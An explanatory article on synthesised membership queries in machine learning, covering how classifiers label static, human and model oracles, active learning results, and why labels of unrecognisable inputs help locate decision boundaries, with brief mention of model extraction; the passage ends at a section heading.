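# Synthetic inputs that humans cannot recognise: what their labels reveal, and what follows for model copying and for trained models

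## What does it mean to synthesise an input and have it labelled?

In machine learning, a synthesised query is an input that a learning program constructs and submits for labelling. Learning theory calls it a membership query, because the label shows whether the input belongs to a given class. The input need not occur naturally. It is *unrecognisable* if a person sees no instance of any of the classes in it, as with a picture of static or a string of random words. The *oracle* is whatever supplies the label. People make poor oracles for unrecognisable inputs, but a trained model returns a label for every one. Researchers have used those labels to train a second model, and attackers have used them to copy or fool the first.

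Handwritten digits are the usual small example. The MNIST collection holds 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of the digits 0 to 9, each a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels. A classifier for MNIST takes in the 784 pixel values and computes ten scores, one per digit. A function called the softmax then turns the scores $z_0, \dots, z_9$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

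The classifier's answer is the digit with the largest probability. The calculation does not check whether the 784 numbers came from handwriting. Any 784 numbers produce ten scores, the ten probabilities add up to one, and (barring an exact tie) one of them is the largest. There is no eleventh class for "not a digit" unless the designer adds one. So a classifier labels every possible input, including noise.

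The label on noise also often comes with high confidence, because the exponentials turn small leads in score into large leads in probability. A score that exceeds each of the other nine by 5 gets 94% of the probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a small MNIST network that got only 1.69% of the test digits wrong, then gave it random noise. The top class received 91% of the probability on average for Gaussian noise and 83% for uniform noise, compared with 86% for real digits that the network got wrong. A randomly picked test digit got a higher top probability than a randomly picked noise image about 90% of the time for Gaussian noise and 99% for uniform noise. But someone who saw only the answer "7, 91%" could not tell from it that the input was noise. *Safer Classification by Synthesis*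 (2017) offers a geometrical reason: the classifier's confidence roughly follows an input's distance from the place where the answer would change, and an image unlike anything in the training data can be far from there.

Ordinary classifiers assign a class to every input, but this is a convention that designers can drop. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) describes a modified MNIST network that, after a little retraining, leaves almost all random images unclassified.

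### How much of the input space is static

Each pixel takes one of 256 shades, so there are $256^{784}$ possible images of this size, or about $10^{1888}$. François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, quoted in Dejan's *Why deep learning works*, notes that this is far more than the number of atoms in the universe, and that very few of the images would look like valid digits.

Readable digits are very few only as a fraction of the possible images; their absolute number is huge. If every pixel in one clear image of a 4 could vary over 16 neighbouring shades, there would be $16^{784}$ versions, about $10^{944}$, and a person would still read each as a 4. That number is the square root of the total number of possible images, so these versions make up one part in $10^{944}$ of the total. Adding every other way that anyone has ever written a digit hardly changes the fraction. Someone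 who picked pixel values at random would see only static and would never reach a digit. *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) makes the same point about photographs: images that look like noise fill almost all of pixel space.

Natural examples lie in a small part of the space called the *data manifold*. In geometry, a manifold is a smooth, possibly curved surface that may have far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Slanting a handwritten 7 slightly more moves it along the manifold to another plausible 7, while changing pixels at random soon moves it off. Manning's *Fundamentals of machine learning* notes that the pixel-by-pixel average of two digits usually isn't a digit, which shows that the surface is curved.

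The dimension of this surface has to be estimated. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used the distances from each image to its nearest neighbours. Doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours on a line, multiplies it by four on a flat sheet, and multiplies it by $2^d$ in $d$ dimensions, so the rate of growth shows the dimension. For MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, they got 7 when they used three neighbours and 13 when they used twenty. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compares eight methods on images of the digit 1 alone; seven gave values between about 8 and 15, and the eighth gave 85. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) cites work that rebuilt MNIST images accurately from only five numbers each. Pope and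 colleagues call the idea that natural images lie on or near such a surface controversial, though they think the evidence favours it. The exact dimension matters little for what follows, because all of these estimates are far below 784.

An input outside the manifold is *off-manifold*, but people may still be able to recognise it. For example, a 7 with a little noise added is off-manifold but still easy to read. *In-distribution* data come from the same source as the model's training data. For an MNIST classifier, an unused digit from the MNIST test set is in-distribution, but a typed letter is not.

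The *decision boundary* is the set of points where a classifier's label changes from one class to another. If someone gradually blends an image that the classifier labels 3 into one that it labels 8, the label has to change somewhere along the way, and the image at which it changes lies on the boundary. The boundary also extends beyond the data manifold, through images that look like static, because the classifier labels those too.

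### Where labelled data can come from

A learner can get labelled inputs in three ways, and they differ in who picks the input.

The simplest way to get labelled examples is to take them at random from the world. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, a founding paper of learning theory, modelled this as a routine named EXAMPLES, which takes no input and returns a positive instance of the concept, drawn with the frequencies found in nature. Valiant also defined a second routine, ORACLE, which takes an input chosen by the learner and returns 1 if the concept holds and 0 if it doesn't. Valiant wanted some natural examples as well as the oracle because a concept might be true of only one input, and a learner with only the oracle would then need an exponentially long search to find it. Finding an image of a digit this way is nearly as hard. If a learner that has never seen a digit sends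 random pixels to a person, the person will answer "not a digit" practically every time.

In *pool-based* learning, the learner has a collection of natural, unlabelled examples and chooses which to send to the oracle. This is useful when examples are easy to collect and labels are hard to get. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) illustrates it with 400 points from two overlapping clouds, one per class. A simple classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen labelled points was right 70% of the time. When the learner instead chose 30 points because they lay closest to its current boundary, accuracy rose to 90%. The gain was smaller on real text. In sorting baseball messages from hockey messages, 30 chosen labels gave 81% accuracy and 30 random ones gave 73%. In a common variant, examples arrive one at a time and the learner decides immediately whether to request a label for each.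 In both cases the examples occur naturally, so the oracle gets sensible inputs to label.

Query synthesis lets the learner request a label for any point in the input space. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) notes that this includes points with zero probability of occurring in nature. The learner can therefore query the points it is most uncertain about, without waiting for a similar natural example. It can also easily produce inputs that make no sense. *Active learning for data streams* (Cacciarelli and Kulahci, 2023) gives the example of a mixture between a number and a letter, which a human annotator cannot label.

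### Who or what can answer

Whether a senseless query is a problem depends on the oracle. Valiant allowed the oracle to be a human expert, a database of past observations, a deduction system or some combination of these. The oracles that matter for synthesised queries are a person, a laboratory experiment and a trained model.

A person can label inputs that they recognise, but Settles calls labelling arbitrary inputs "awkward" for a human annotator. A 1992 trial with handwritten characters ran into this problem. The annotator could truthfully answer "none of these", but repeating that answer would give a learner little information about the boundary between 3s and 8s.

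An experiment can label any input that the laboratory can physically prepare. Settles describes a robot that King and colleagues used to study yeast metabolism. Each query was a mutant strain and a mixture of chemicals to grow it in, and the label was whether the yeast thrived. A program invented the combinations and the robot tested them. Materials for the queries chosen this way cost a third as much as they would have if the robot had always run the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as for random experiments. The yeast either grows or doesn't, so a query has a correct label even if no yeast ever met such a mixture in the wild.

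Only a model can label every array of the right size, and it does so in a fraction of a second at a tiny cost. The label takes one of two forms. A *hard label* is only the name of the most probable class, such as "8". A *soft label* is the full list of class probabilities, such as 70% for 8, 25% for 3 and the remaining 5% spread over the other digits.

When one model labels inputs and another learns to imitate the labels, the first is the *teacher* and the second is the *student*. For example, a large, slow digit classifier might teach a small one that fits on a phone. Papers on attacks use the terms "victim" and "substitute" instead. The training is called *distillation*, and the inputs on which the student imitates the teacher are the *transfer set*, which could be 10,000 unlabelled digits or 10,000 squares of static. Distillation is *data-free* when it uses no natural examples, as with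 the static. Copying a model through its query interface without the owner's consent is *model extraction*. Settles already treated a model that imitates another model as a kind of active learner whose oracle is a machine, and noted that the learner may draw its queries from existing data or invent them.

Unlike in the yeast case, when the oracle is a model, an input can have no correct label and still receive an informative one. If averaging the pixels of a 3 and an 8 produces a grey smudge in which nobody sees a digit, the smudge has no correct label. The classifier still labels it, say as "3" with 55% of the probability. That label places the smudge on the 3 side of the decision boundary, which the labels of the two original images did not show, and the narrow margin suggests that the boundary may be close.

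### Learning the concept and copying the labeller

How informative a label is depends on the learner's aim. The aim may be to learn the concept, such as what makes a digit a 3, or to copy the labeller, which means predicting what this particular classifier will output.

Each has its own measure. *Accuracy* is how often a student is right on natural test data. *Fidelity* is how often it agrees with its teacher. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, write the two, in essence, as

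$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D_A}[\,\text{student}(x)=y\,], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \Pr_{x\sim D_F}[\,\text{student}(x)=\text{teacher}(x)\,]$$

where $y$ is the true label, $D_A$ is the natural source of examples and $D_F$ is whatever source of inputs one chooses for the comparison.

Suppose a teacher labels 9,800 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits correctly. A student that repeats all its answers, including the mistakes, has 98% accuracy and 100% fidelity. A student that gets every digit right has 100% accuracy but 98% fidelity, so it is a worse copy. A student that makes 200 mistakes on a different set of digits has the same accuracy as the teacher but only 96% fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that accuracy and fidelity conflict as goals whenever the teacher is imperfect. Access to the same data doesn't guarantee a faithful copy either. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity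 Model Extraction* (2024) cites a case in which the copier had the teacher's full training data and training settings but reached at most 93.4% fidelity.

With the yeast, matching the labeller and getting the right answer are nearly the same aim, because the labeller is the process under study. When the labeller is a model, the two aims differ slightly on natural digits, because the teacher mislabels some of them. On static they differ completely, because the learner can match the teacher's labels but there is no right answer.

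This is why a fidelity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs it was measured on. Valiant's learner had to do well on examples drawn from their natural distribution. Chandrasekaran and colleagues observe that this measure no longer suits a learner that makes up its own queries. For functions of yes-or-no inputs, they instead draw inputs uniformly from all the possible ones and count how often student and teacher differ. With 28 by 28 images, nearly every input drawn this way would be static, so a student could agree with its teacher on all but a vanishing fraction of inputs and still get every handwritten digit wrong. A student could also match its teacher on digits while its labels for noise have nothing in common with the teacher's. Only a student that agrees with its teacher on every possible input, which Jagielski and colleagues call functionally equivalent, is guaranteed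 to avoid both failures.

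## What happens when a person must label an input they cannot recognise?

*Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* (Baum and Lang, 1990) described a way to build a neural network by inventing inputs and requesting their labels. The method worked well when computer programs supplied the labels. Two years later, Baum and Lang tried it on handwritten digits with people supplying the labels, and it did worse than a simple rule that needed no answers to queries.

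### Searching between two examples

The network to be learned has two layers of threshold units. A unit in the first layer, called a hidden unit, computes a weighted sum of the inputs, then outputs 1 if the sum passes a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The points where the sum equals the threshold form a hyperplane, a flat surface that cuts the input space in two. Baum and Lang find each hidden unit by finding its hyperplane.

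1. Take one example that the oracle labels positive and one that it labels negative. The network treats them differently, so at least one hidden unit must too, and its hyperplane must cross the straight line between them.
2. Request the label of the midpoint. If it is positive, the label flips somewhere between the midpoint and the negative example, and if it is negative, somewhere in the other half. Keep halving. After $b$ queries the learner knows the crossing point to within $2^{-b}$ of the line's length.
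3. Move a small distance from the crossing point in a new direction and search for the hyperplane again. With $n$ input values, $n$ such points give $n$ equations, whose solution is the unit's weights.
4. Repeat with other pairs of examples to find other hidden units, then fit the second layer to ordinary training examples.

For images of 28 by 28 pixels, $n$ is 784. At ten queries per point, one hidden unit requires at least 7,840 labels. A person would need days to provide that many, though a program could do it easily.

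The labels were useful when a program supplied them. On target networks with 200 inputs and 30 hidden units, query learning reached 99% accuracy in an hour and a half. Backpropagation, the standard way to train a network from examples, fitted only 90% of the training data after 150 hours. When the target had 200 hidden units, the search found at least 197 of them in each of five trials.

Another test was parity, which is whether a list of 200 bits contains an odd number of 1s. The midpoint between two such lists contains halves, for which parity is not defined, so a person would have no basis for labelling it. Baum and Lang instead used a network that computes parity correctly for bits, and let its output define parity for everything in between. The learner then reached 99.7% accuracy on real bit lists after finding only 46 of the 200 hyperplanes. So a program can label inputs to which the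 concept does not apply, and those labels can still help a learner classify valid inputs.

### The 1992 trial

If the two starting examples are images $x_+$ and $x_-$, every query in the first search is a blend of them:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_+ + t\,x_-$$

Halfway along the line between the two digits, the blend shows both at half strength, one on top of the other. Each answer moves the search closer to the point where the label flips, so the oracle finds most of the queries about as ambiguous as they can be. Successive queries also become hard to tell apart, since the eighth is only 1/256 of the line away from the seventh and no pixel changes by more than one of its 256 shades. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes a typical query in the 1992 trial as a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and reports that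 people's answers were very inconsistent.

The fullest later account is in a master's thesis, *Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015), which quotes the 1992 paper on its procedure. Lang and Baum expected errors if people had to type a label for each blend as the images flashed up one after another, so they had people scan through the images with a mouse and click on one that seemed to lie "right at the edge of recognizability". The program started from two labelled images, such as a 4 and a 7, and used the clicks to compute a single hyperplane separating the two digits.

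Lang and Baum compared this method with five others. Three were standard learning algorithms that received additional real digits, and all three did better. The other two were baselines that used only the two starting images. One placed the hyperplane at the midpoint between the images, at right angles to the line joining them. It also did significantly better than the hyperplane from the clicks, so the learner would have done better to ignore the people's answers and assume a right angle. The other baseline, a randomly tilted hyperplane through the midpoint, did worse than the hyperplane from the clicks.

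The geometry of the 1990 algorithm suggests why imprecise answers are so harmful. If the learner locates two points on the boundary, a sideways distance $s$ apart, each with an error of up to $e$, the slope it computes between them can be wrong by as much as $2e/s$. When a program answers correctly through ten halvings of the line, $e$ is about a thousandth of the line's length. With $s$ at a tenth of that length, the slope is off by at most 0.02, or about one degree. If a person's clicks vary by a tenth of the line's length, the slope at the same spacing can be off by 2, or 63 degrees. A hyperplane in 784 dimensions can tilt in 783 directions, and the learner can make this kind of error in each of them.

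According to Bary, this one trial persuaded many researchers that synthesised queries are useless in practice. Bary disagrees, arguing that finding the border between two digits is an unnatural task and that the algorithm did not use extra real examples. The second objection doesn't explain why the right-angle baseline won, since that baseline had no extra examples either. The first is stronger, because Lang and Baum tested only one way of questioning people, and it required precision at the border between digits, where people are least precise.

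### No right answer, or an unreliable one

A person may struggle to label a query because it has no correct label or because the correct label is hard to recognise. A blur between a 5 and a 7 may not be a digit, in which case either label is made up and polling a hundred people would show only how they split. A badly written 7 does have a correct label, because its writer meant a 7, but readers may disagree about it and one reader may change their mind. Angluin and colleagues note that psychologists have found people are usually inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends.

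Repeating the question can fix unreliable answers if the errors are independent. If someone is wrong 30% of the time, the majority of eleven answers will be wrong in only about 8% of cases. But repetition doesn't help if the person makes the same mistake every time, or if the input is right at the border, where the answers split evenly. The search in Baum and Lang's algorithm moves directly towards this border.

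Theorists responded by including bad answers in their model of the oracle. Angluin and colleagues let the oracle reply "I don't know" on a set of inputs that an adversary picks to make learning as hard as possible. The learner may classify those inputs however it likes, because the label hardly matters when a person can't recognise the input. In a harder version, the oracle gives wrong answers on the adversary's inputs without warning. Even then, a learner can efficiently find rules of the form "fever and rash, or cough and chills" (any number of alternatives, with no "not" in them), though its running time grows with the number and length of the inputs that get wrong answers. It also needs a second oracle that checks a complete proposed rule and returns a counterexample if there is one.

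*Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries* (Blum, Chalasani and colleagues, 1997) studies bad answers near the boundary, where Lang and Baum had met them. In its model, the oracle may answer wrongly or say "don't care" near the boundary, and natural examples never fall in that region. Under those conditions, an extension of Baum's own algorithm can learn any overlap of two halfspaces (a halfspace is everything on one side of a hyperplane). For example, if no real digit lies in the gap between the 5s and the 7s, a learner can draw its boundary anywhere in the gap without losing accuracy, provided that its method doesn't rely on exact answers from inside the gap. An empty gap is a strong assumption for handwriting, though, because some people's 7s look like 1s.

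An "I don't know" can help show where the border is if people give up more often as an input gets closer to it. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, analyse a learner that uses abstentions as well as labels and automatically needs fewer queries when the labeller is better informed or less noisy.

People also make up their minds as they go. Someone sorting web pages into "basketball" and "other" may have no trouble until a page selling basketball jerseys turns up. They skip it, and skip the next few like it, then decide on a policy and label all such pages the same way. Huang, Li and colleagues, in *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany*, a 2016 paper, model this by giving each new query from an undecided region a fixed probability $\beta$ of triggering the decision. In the simplest case, with one undecided region and a perfect rule available, the number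 of queries needed is at most

$$M_{1} + M_{2} + \frac{3}{\beta}\ln\frac{4}{\delta}$$

where $M_1$ is the usual bound for an oracle that always answers, $M_2$ is the bound for learning from the decided region alone, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. If one query in twenty triggers a decision and $\delta$ is 5%, the last term is about 263 queries. This is a worst case. If the undecided region is small enough, the learner can finish without ever needing the decision. The model suits jerseys, where the labeller has to settle what the category means. It offers less for static, because there is no sensible policy to arrive at.

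### Keeping the query readable

Instead of tolerating bad answers, researchers can try to avoid causing them. Generative models, which learn to produce new images resembling real ones, seemed a natural way to do this. In *Generative Adversarial Active Learning*, Zhu and Bento (2017) searched such a model's possible outputs for the images the current classifier was least certain about, and submitted those for labelling. *A comprehensive survey on deep active learning in medical image analysis* (2023) reports that the images were poor and many had no distinguishable class. Zhu and Bento themselves reported that the method did clearly worse than labelling randomly chosen real images.

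*Adversarial Sampling for Active Learning* (2018) reports a rerun with a generator that made higher-quality images. At first the classifier was more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen real examples. After about 350 labelled images, its accuracy stopped rising and began to fall back towards that baseline, because the new images had become too hard to label reliably. This is much as expected, since the method selects images that confuse the classifier, and as the classifier improves, those are increasingly images that confuse people too.

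*Adversarial Sampling for Active Learning* proposes generating the uncertain image, then finding similar real images in a collection and sending those to the annotator instead of the generated one. In the same comparison, this method was slightly ahead of Zhu and Bento's early on and avoided the later collapse. However, the learner again needs a collection of real images, so it can no longer query arbitrary points.

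Huijser and van Gemert (2017), in *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models*, returned to an interface very close to Lang and Baum's. The annotator sees a row of images in which, say, a 0 gradually turns into an 8, and marks where the change happens. Lang and Baum blended pixels to make the row, but Huijser and van Gemert generate it from points on a line through the internal coordinates of a generative model, where intermediate points tend to decode into plausible digits. They draw the line at right angles to the current estimate of the boundary to make the change as crisp as possible.

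Over 150 queries, this method averaged 82.9% accuracy at telling 0s from 8s in photographs of house numbers, compared with 79.1% when the annotator only labelled single images. On MNIST the figures were 97.2% and 96.0%. But these large comparisons simulated the annotator with a classifier trained on all the true labels. Huijser and van Gemert point out that such a classifier may differ from a person near the boundary, which the annotator has to mark. They ran a separate test with people and concluded that people could mark the boundary effectively. Each query also collects two answers, the change point and the label of an ordinary image, so part of the gain may come from the extra answer. In the rerun reported in *Adversarial Sampling for Active Learning*, the method needed many more annotations to become competitive.

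### Small changes to real examples

*Learning using Local Membership Queries* (Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade, 2012) proposed that the learner should start from a real example and change only a few of its features. The paper's example is a program learning to make medical diagnoses. A program that invents patient records freely may produce one that no doctor can make sense of. If it instead alters a few entries in a real record, a doctor can probably still give a diagnosis, and the program can learn which entries matter by seeing whether the diagnosis changes. A query is *$r$-local* if it differs from some real example in at most $r$ features. With $r=0$ the learner has only its real examples, and with $r=n$, where $n$ is the total number of features, it can ask about any input.

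Even $r=1$ can make a large difference. Suppose the label depends on whether an unknown subset of the features contains an odd number of 1s. This is notoriously difficult to learn from random examples if some of the labels are wrong. With local queries, the learner can flip one feature at a time, and the correct label changes exactly when that feature belongs to the subset. One pass over the features identifies the subset if the labels are correct, and a few repeats with different starting examples correct for random errors.

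Awasthi and colleagues proved that a learner can efficiently find any rule expressible as a polynomial with few terms, such as a shallow decision tree, by changing features of examples. The number of features changed grows only logarithmically with $n$ and the number of terms. The proof requires that changing one feature never makes an example much rarer or much more common in nature. As they acknowledge, this is nearly the same as assuming that slightly altered examples still look natural, which was the original appeal of local queries.

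Without such an assumption, the benefit shrinks. *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (2016) proves that for several important families of rules, queries that change up to $n^{0.99}$ features don't help, because any efficient algorithm that used them could be turned into one that used no queries. The theorem concerns large $n$, but for a sense of scale, $784^{0.99}$ is about 733. One of these families is finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time, and these are known to be learnable when queries are unrestricted. For such problems, the useful synthesised queries are the strange, remote inputs that people can't label.

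Text suits small changes well, because a sentence with one word altered is usually still readable. Bary tested a related idea on tweets that crowd workers had labelled as positive, negative or neutral. The workers had also marked the words that conveyed the feeling, which gives a learner roughly the information it would get by changing each word and asking for a new label. A classifier restricted to the marked words used 1,391 words instead of 3,182. With only a tenth of the 8,439 training tweets, 77% of the tweets it labelled positive were positive. The classifier that used all 3,182 words reached only 71% with the whole training set. Automatic methods that picked the same number of words helped much less, so the gain came from people's knowledge and not merely from a shorter list. The workers in this test read only real tweets, but in 2019 Schumann and Rehbein used a generative model to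 write new sentences for people to label. They reported results competitive with choosing real sentences from a pool, and less time spent on annotation.

### Oracles that measure

These difficulties come from asking for a judgement. When the label is the outcome of a physical process, a strange input is no harder to label than a familiar one. Settles mentions a learner that predicts the position of a robot's hand from the angles of its arm joints. It can choose any angles the arm can reach, and the hand will always have a position, however odd the posture. King's yeast robot also gets its labels from a physical process, by running experiments. Measurements have errors too, but averaging repeated experiments gives a better estimate of a fact about yeast, whereas the average of many answers about a blur reflects the people who gave them.

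A simulation can sometimes label inputs in place of a person. The medical imaging survey describes work by Chen and colleagues on predicting, from heart scans, how much calcium had built up in a narrowed aortic valve. They generated scans that their model was uncertain about and used a physics simulation to label them. This made labelling up to ten times as efficient as generating scans at random. The labels are only as accurate as the simulated physics, but the simulation labels odd-looking scans as consistently as ordinary ones.

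### What guesses about static reveal

People's answers about unrecognisable images can still reveal what they were looking for. In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations* (2003), the psychologists Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns showed observers 20,000 images of random noise and told them that half contained a letter S, though none did. The observers reported seeing an S in many of them. Gosselin and Schyns then subtracted the average of the "no" images from the average of the "yes" images, and the result looked like a blurry S. A second experiment, in which observers looked for a smile on a face, also produced a picture of the smile.

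A simple model explains how this can happen. Suppose the observer has a mental template $w$, a pattern of light and dark, and says "yes" when a noise image $x$ happens to match it well enough. Every pixel is random and independent of the others, so any pattern unrelated to the template turns up equally often under "yes" and "no" and cancels out. What remains is the template:

$$\text{average}(x \mid \text{yes}) - \text{average}(x \mid \text{no}) \;\propto\; w$$

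Recovering the template takes many answers, because any single noise image matches it only slightly. If the match accounted for a tenth of the variation behind the answers and the rest were random, an image of 784 pixels would need about 12,000 answers before the template was as strong as the leftover noise. A few dozen answers per image pair, as in a boundary search, would be far too few.

Carl Vondrick and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning in *Learning Visual Biases from Human Imagination* (2015). They generated random values for the features that a computer-vision system uses to describe pictures, converted these into images, and asked online workers whether they saw, for example, a car. Averaging the answers gave a template that could pick out cars in real photographs at better than chance, although it was made without any real photographs. The template was much weaker than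 a classifier trained on real images, and was mainly useful for guiding such a classifier when there were very few real examples to learn from.

In both studies the images were random, so the S and the car must have come from the people. When Vondrick and colleagues asked for a "sports ball", the template from workers in India was red, like a cricket ball, and the one from workers in the United States was brown or orange, like an American football or a basketball. A learner trained on their answers would learn what each group expected a ball to look like, which is useful to the extent that those expectations match the balls it must later classify.

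## Why can the label of a meaningless input locate a decision boundary?

Each label rules out every candidate boundary that would have given the input a different label, so a learner gains more from a label that rules out more of the remaining candidates. An input can split those candidates evenly whether or not a human would recognise it.

In the simplest case, a classifier takes a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if it is above some unknown threshold. A learner with $n$ randomly chosen labelled examples knows only that the threshold lies between the nearest example on each side, and these are typically about $1/n$ away from it. Finding the threshold to within $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $1/\varepsilon$ labels, or about 1,000 for a precision of 0.001. A learner that chooses its own queries can halve the remaining range with each label, as Baum and Lang's algorithm does, so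 it needs only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ labels, or about ten for the same precision.

In one dimension, the learner can get this saving without inventing inputs. It could collect a few thousand unlabelled numbers, sort them and run the same search along the list. In two dimensions, natural examples can be far less useful than invented ones.

### Finding a line from outside the data

Suppose a classifier takes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, each between 0 and 100, and answers "above" or "below" depending on which side of the line $y = x$ the point lies. The learner knows only that the boundary is straight and runs from the left edge of this square to the right edge. All natural data have $x$ between 20 and 80, so a query at $x = 0$ or $x = 100$ is like static, in that it never occurs naturally but the classifier still labels it.

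The learner sets $x = 0$ and bisects $y$ ten times. This narrows the crossing point from a range of 100 to one of $100/1024$, or about 0.098, so the middle of that range is at most 0.049 from the true crossing point. Ten more queries do the same at $x = 100$. The learner then joins the two estimates with a straight line. At any point between them, the error in the line's height is a weighted average of the errors at the two ends, so it can't exceed 0.049 either. Twenty queries, all from outside the data region, have located the line to within 0.05 throughout that region. If the natural points are spread evenly over all heights, the estimated line mislabels at most about one in 2,000 of them.

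The choice of places to search matters. If the learner searches at $x_1$ and $x_2$ with an error of up to $e$ each time, its line can be wrong at $x$ by as much as

$$e \cdot \frac{|x - x_1| + |x - x_2|}{|x_1 - x_2|}.$$

Anywhere between $x_1$ and $x_2$ the fraction equals 1. But if the learner searches at $x = 0$ and $x = 10$, the fraction at $x = 80$ is $(80 + 70)/10 = 15$, and the possible error there grows to about 0.73. This magnification is also why people's imprecise clicks did so much harm in Lang and Baum's trial. When the labels are exact, a few extra queries can offset it. Four more bisections in each search divide the error by 16, so 28 queries from one edge of the square locate the boundary as well as 20 from both edges.

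The learner can also be certain of many labels without knowing exactly where the line is. In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026), Otto, Kurtz and colleagues work out which ones. Any point between two "below" points must be "below". But the labels reach further than that. If A is "below" and B is "above", every point beyond A on the ray from B through A must also be "below", because a straight line can't cross the ray twice. In general, a point $x$ is certainly "below" if weights $u_i \ge 0$ exist such that

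$$x = \sum_{\text{below}} u_i x_i - \sum_{\text{above}} u_i x_i, \qquad \sum_{\text{below}} u_i - \sum_{\text{above}} u_i = 1,$$

where the $x_i$ are the points already labelled. A computer can check this quickly for any point. In the example, the searches at both edges leave only a strip about 0.1 high undecided. After the searches at $x = 0$ and $x = 10$, the undecided strip fans out to a height of nearly 1.5 at $x = 80$.

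### When a pool of natural examples is not enough

In *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026), Wang and Dughmi compare the number of labels that different learners need in the worst case, over all possible boundaries and all distributions of natural data. For half-planes (everything on one side of a line), learning from random examples and choosing examples to label from a pool both take about $1/\varepsilon$ labels to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. With synthesised queries, the number grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

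In their explanation, 1,000 equally common natural examples lie along the parabola $y = x^2$, at $(1, 1)$, $(2, 4)$, $(3, 9)$ and so on. For each point, a straight line parallel to the curve's tangent there separates that point from all the others. The learner knows that the boundary is one of these 1,000 lines, but not which. Querying a natural example and getting the answer "not this one" rules out only one line, so the learner may need 999 labels. Collecting more unlabelled examples doesn't help, because they are all copies of the same 1,000 points.

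But the candidate lines differ in slope. The line that cuts off the point at $x = t$ has slope $2t$, and far to the right a line's height depends almost entirely on its slope. So the learner can query a point at $x = 10{,}000{,}000$, at the height of a line through the origin with slope 1,001. The label shows whether the odd point out is among the first 500 or the last 500, and the learner can keep halving the candidates this way to find it in ten queries.

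Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, proves a version of this with $m$ points. A pool-based learner needs at least $m/2$ labels to succeed three times out of four, even if it is given unlimited unlabelled examples and their distribution, whereas a learner that synthesises its queries needs at most $1 + \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$. For 1,000 points, the pool-based learner needs at least 500 labels and the synthesising learner needs at most 11.

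Wang and Dughmi also give a method that works for half-planes under any distribution.

1. Collect unlabelled natural examples, somewhat more than $1/\varepsilon$ of them. With enough, any line that labels them all correctly will be wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of natural data.
2. Find a *centrepoint*, a point such that every half-plane containing it contains at least a third of the examples. Draw two axes through it so that each quarter of the plane holds at least a sixth of the examples, and rescale so that all of them fit in a square around it.
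3. Query the four corners of the square. If three have the same label, everything in the triangle between them has that label too, which settles at least a third of the examples.
4. Otherwise, the labels split the corners into two neighbouring pairs. Query the centrepoint and the midpoints of the two sides that join corners with different labels. Whatever the answers are, points with the same label now enclose at least one whole quarter.
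5. Repeat with the examples that remain.

Each round uses at most seven queries and settles at least a twelfth of the remaining examples, so $m$ examples need at most about $80 \ln m$ queries. This bound is loose for small collections, but for 40 million examples it is only about 1,400, and doubling the collection adds 56. The positions of the corners and midpoints depend only on the geometry, and the method works whether or not natural examples could occur there.

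The learner needs the unlabelled examples in step 1 to see where natural data lie, and so how precisely it must locate the boundary. Wang and Dughmi point out that a learner that knows nothing about the distribution could find that all the natural data lie where its queries haven't determined the labels. In the $y = x$ example, an error of 0.05 matters little if the data are spread over the square, but if every natural point lay within 0.05 of the line, the learner could mislabel many of them.

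### How large the pool would have to be

A large enough pool eventually contains a natural example close to any query that the learner might invent. Sharma works out when such a pool can replace synthesised queries. For boundaries that pass through the origin, only an input's direction from the origin matters. If natural data occur in every direction (or the opposite one) and never pile up on a single hyperplane, a pool-based learner needs few labels:

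$$O\!\left(n \log^3 n \, \log\frac{n}{\varepsilon\delta}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. This is close to the best possible with synthesised queries.

The learner needs many unlabelled examples instead. It draws natural examples until one points in almost exactly the required direction, and the chance of this shrinks rapidly as the dimension grows. Even when the data are spread evenly over all directions, Sharma's method needs a number of examples exponential in $n$. For any limit set in advance on the size of the unlabelled pool, there is a distribution that meets both conditions but for which the learner again needs about $1/\varepsilon$ labels. Handwritten digits are far from meeting the first condition, since they never resemble most of the images that a learner could generate.

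*Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) shows a similar gap for Gaussian data, which form a round cloud that thins out from its centre. If only a fraction $p$ of natural examples belong to the rarer class, the learner has to label about $1/p$ examples to find one from that class. In many dimensions, two random examples are nearly at right angles as seen from the centre, so finding one rare example helps little in finding the next. The learner needs roughly $d$ rare examples in $d$ dimensions, which takes about $d/p$ labels in total. Choosing which examples to label from a pool of $m$ reduces this only by a factor of about $\log m$. With synthesised queries, the learner needs roughly $1/p + d$ labels. For 784 dimensions and $p = 0.001$, leaving out logarithmic factors, that is about 1,800 labels instead of 784,000.

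### Distant labels need shared parameters

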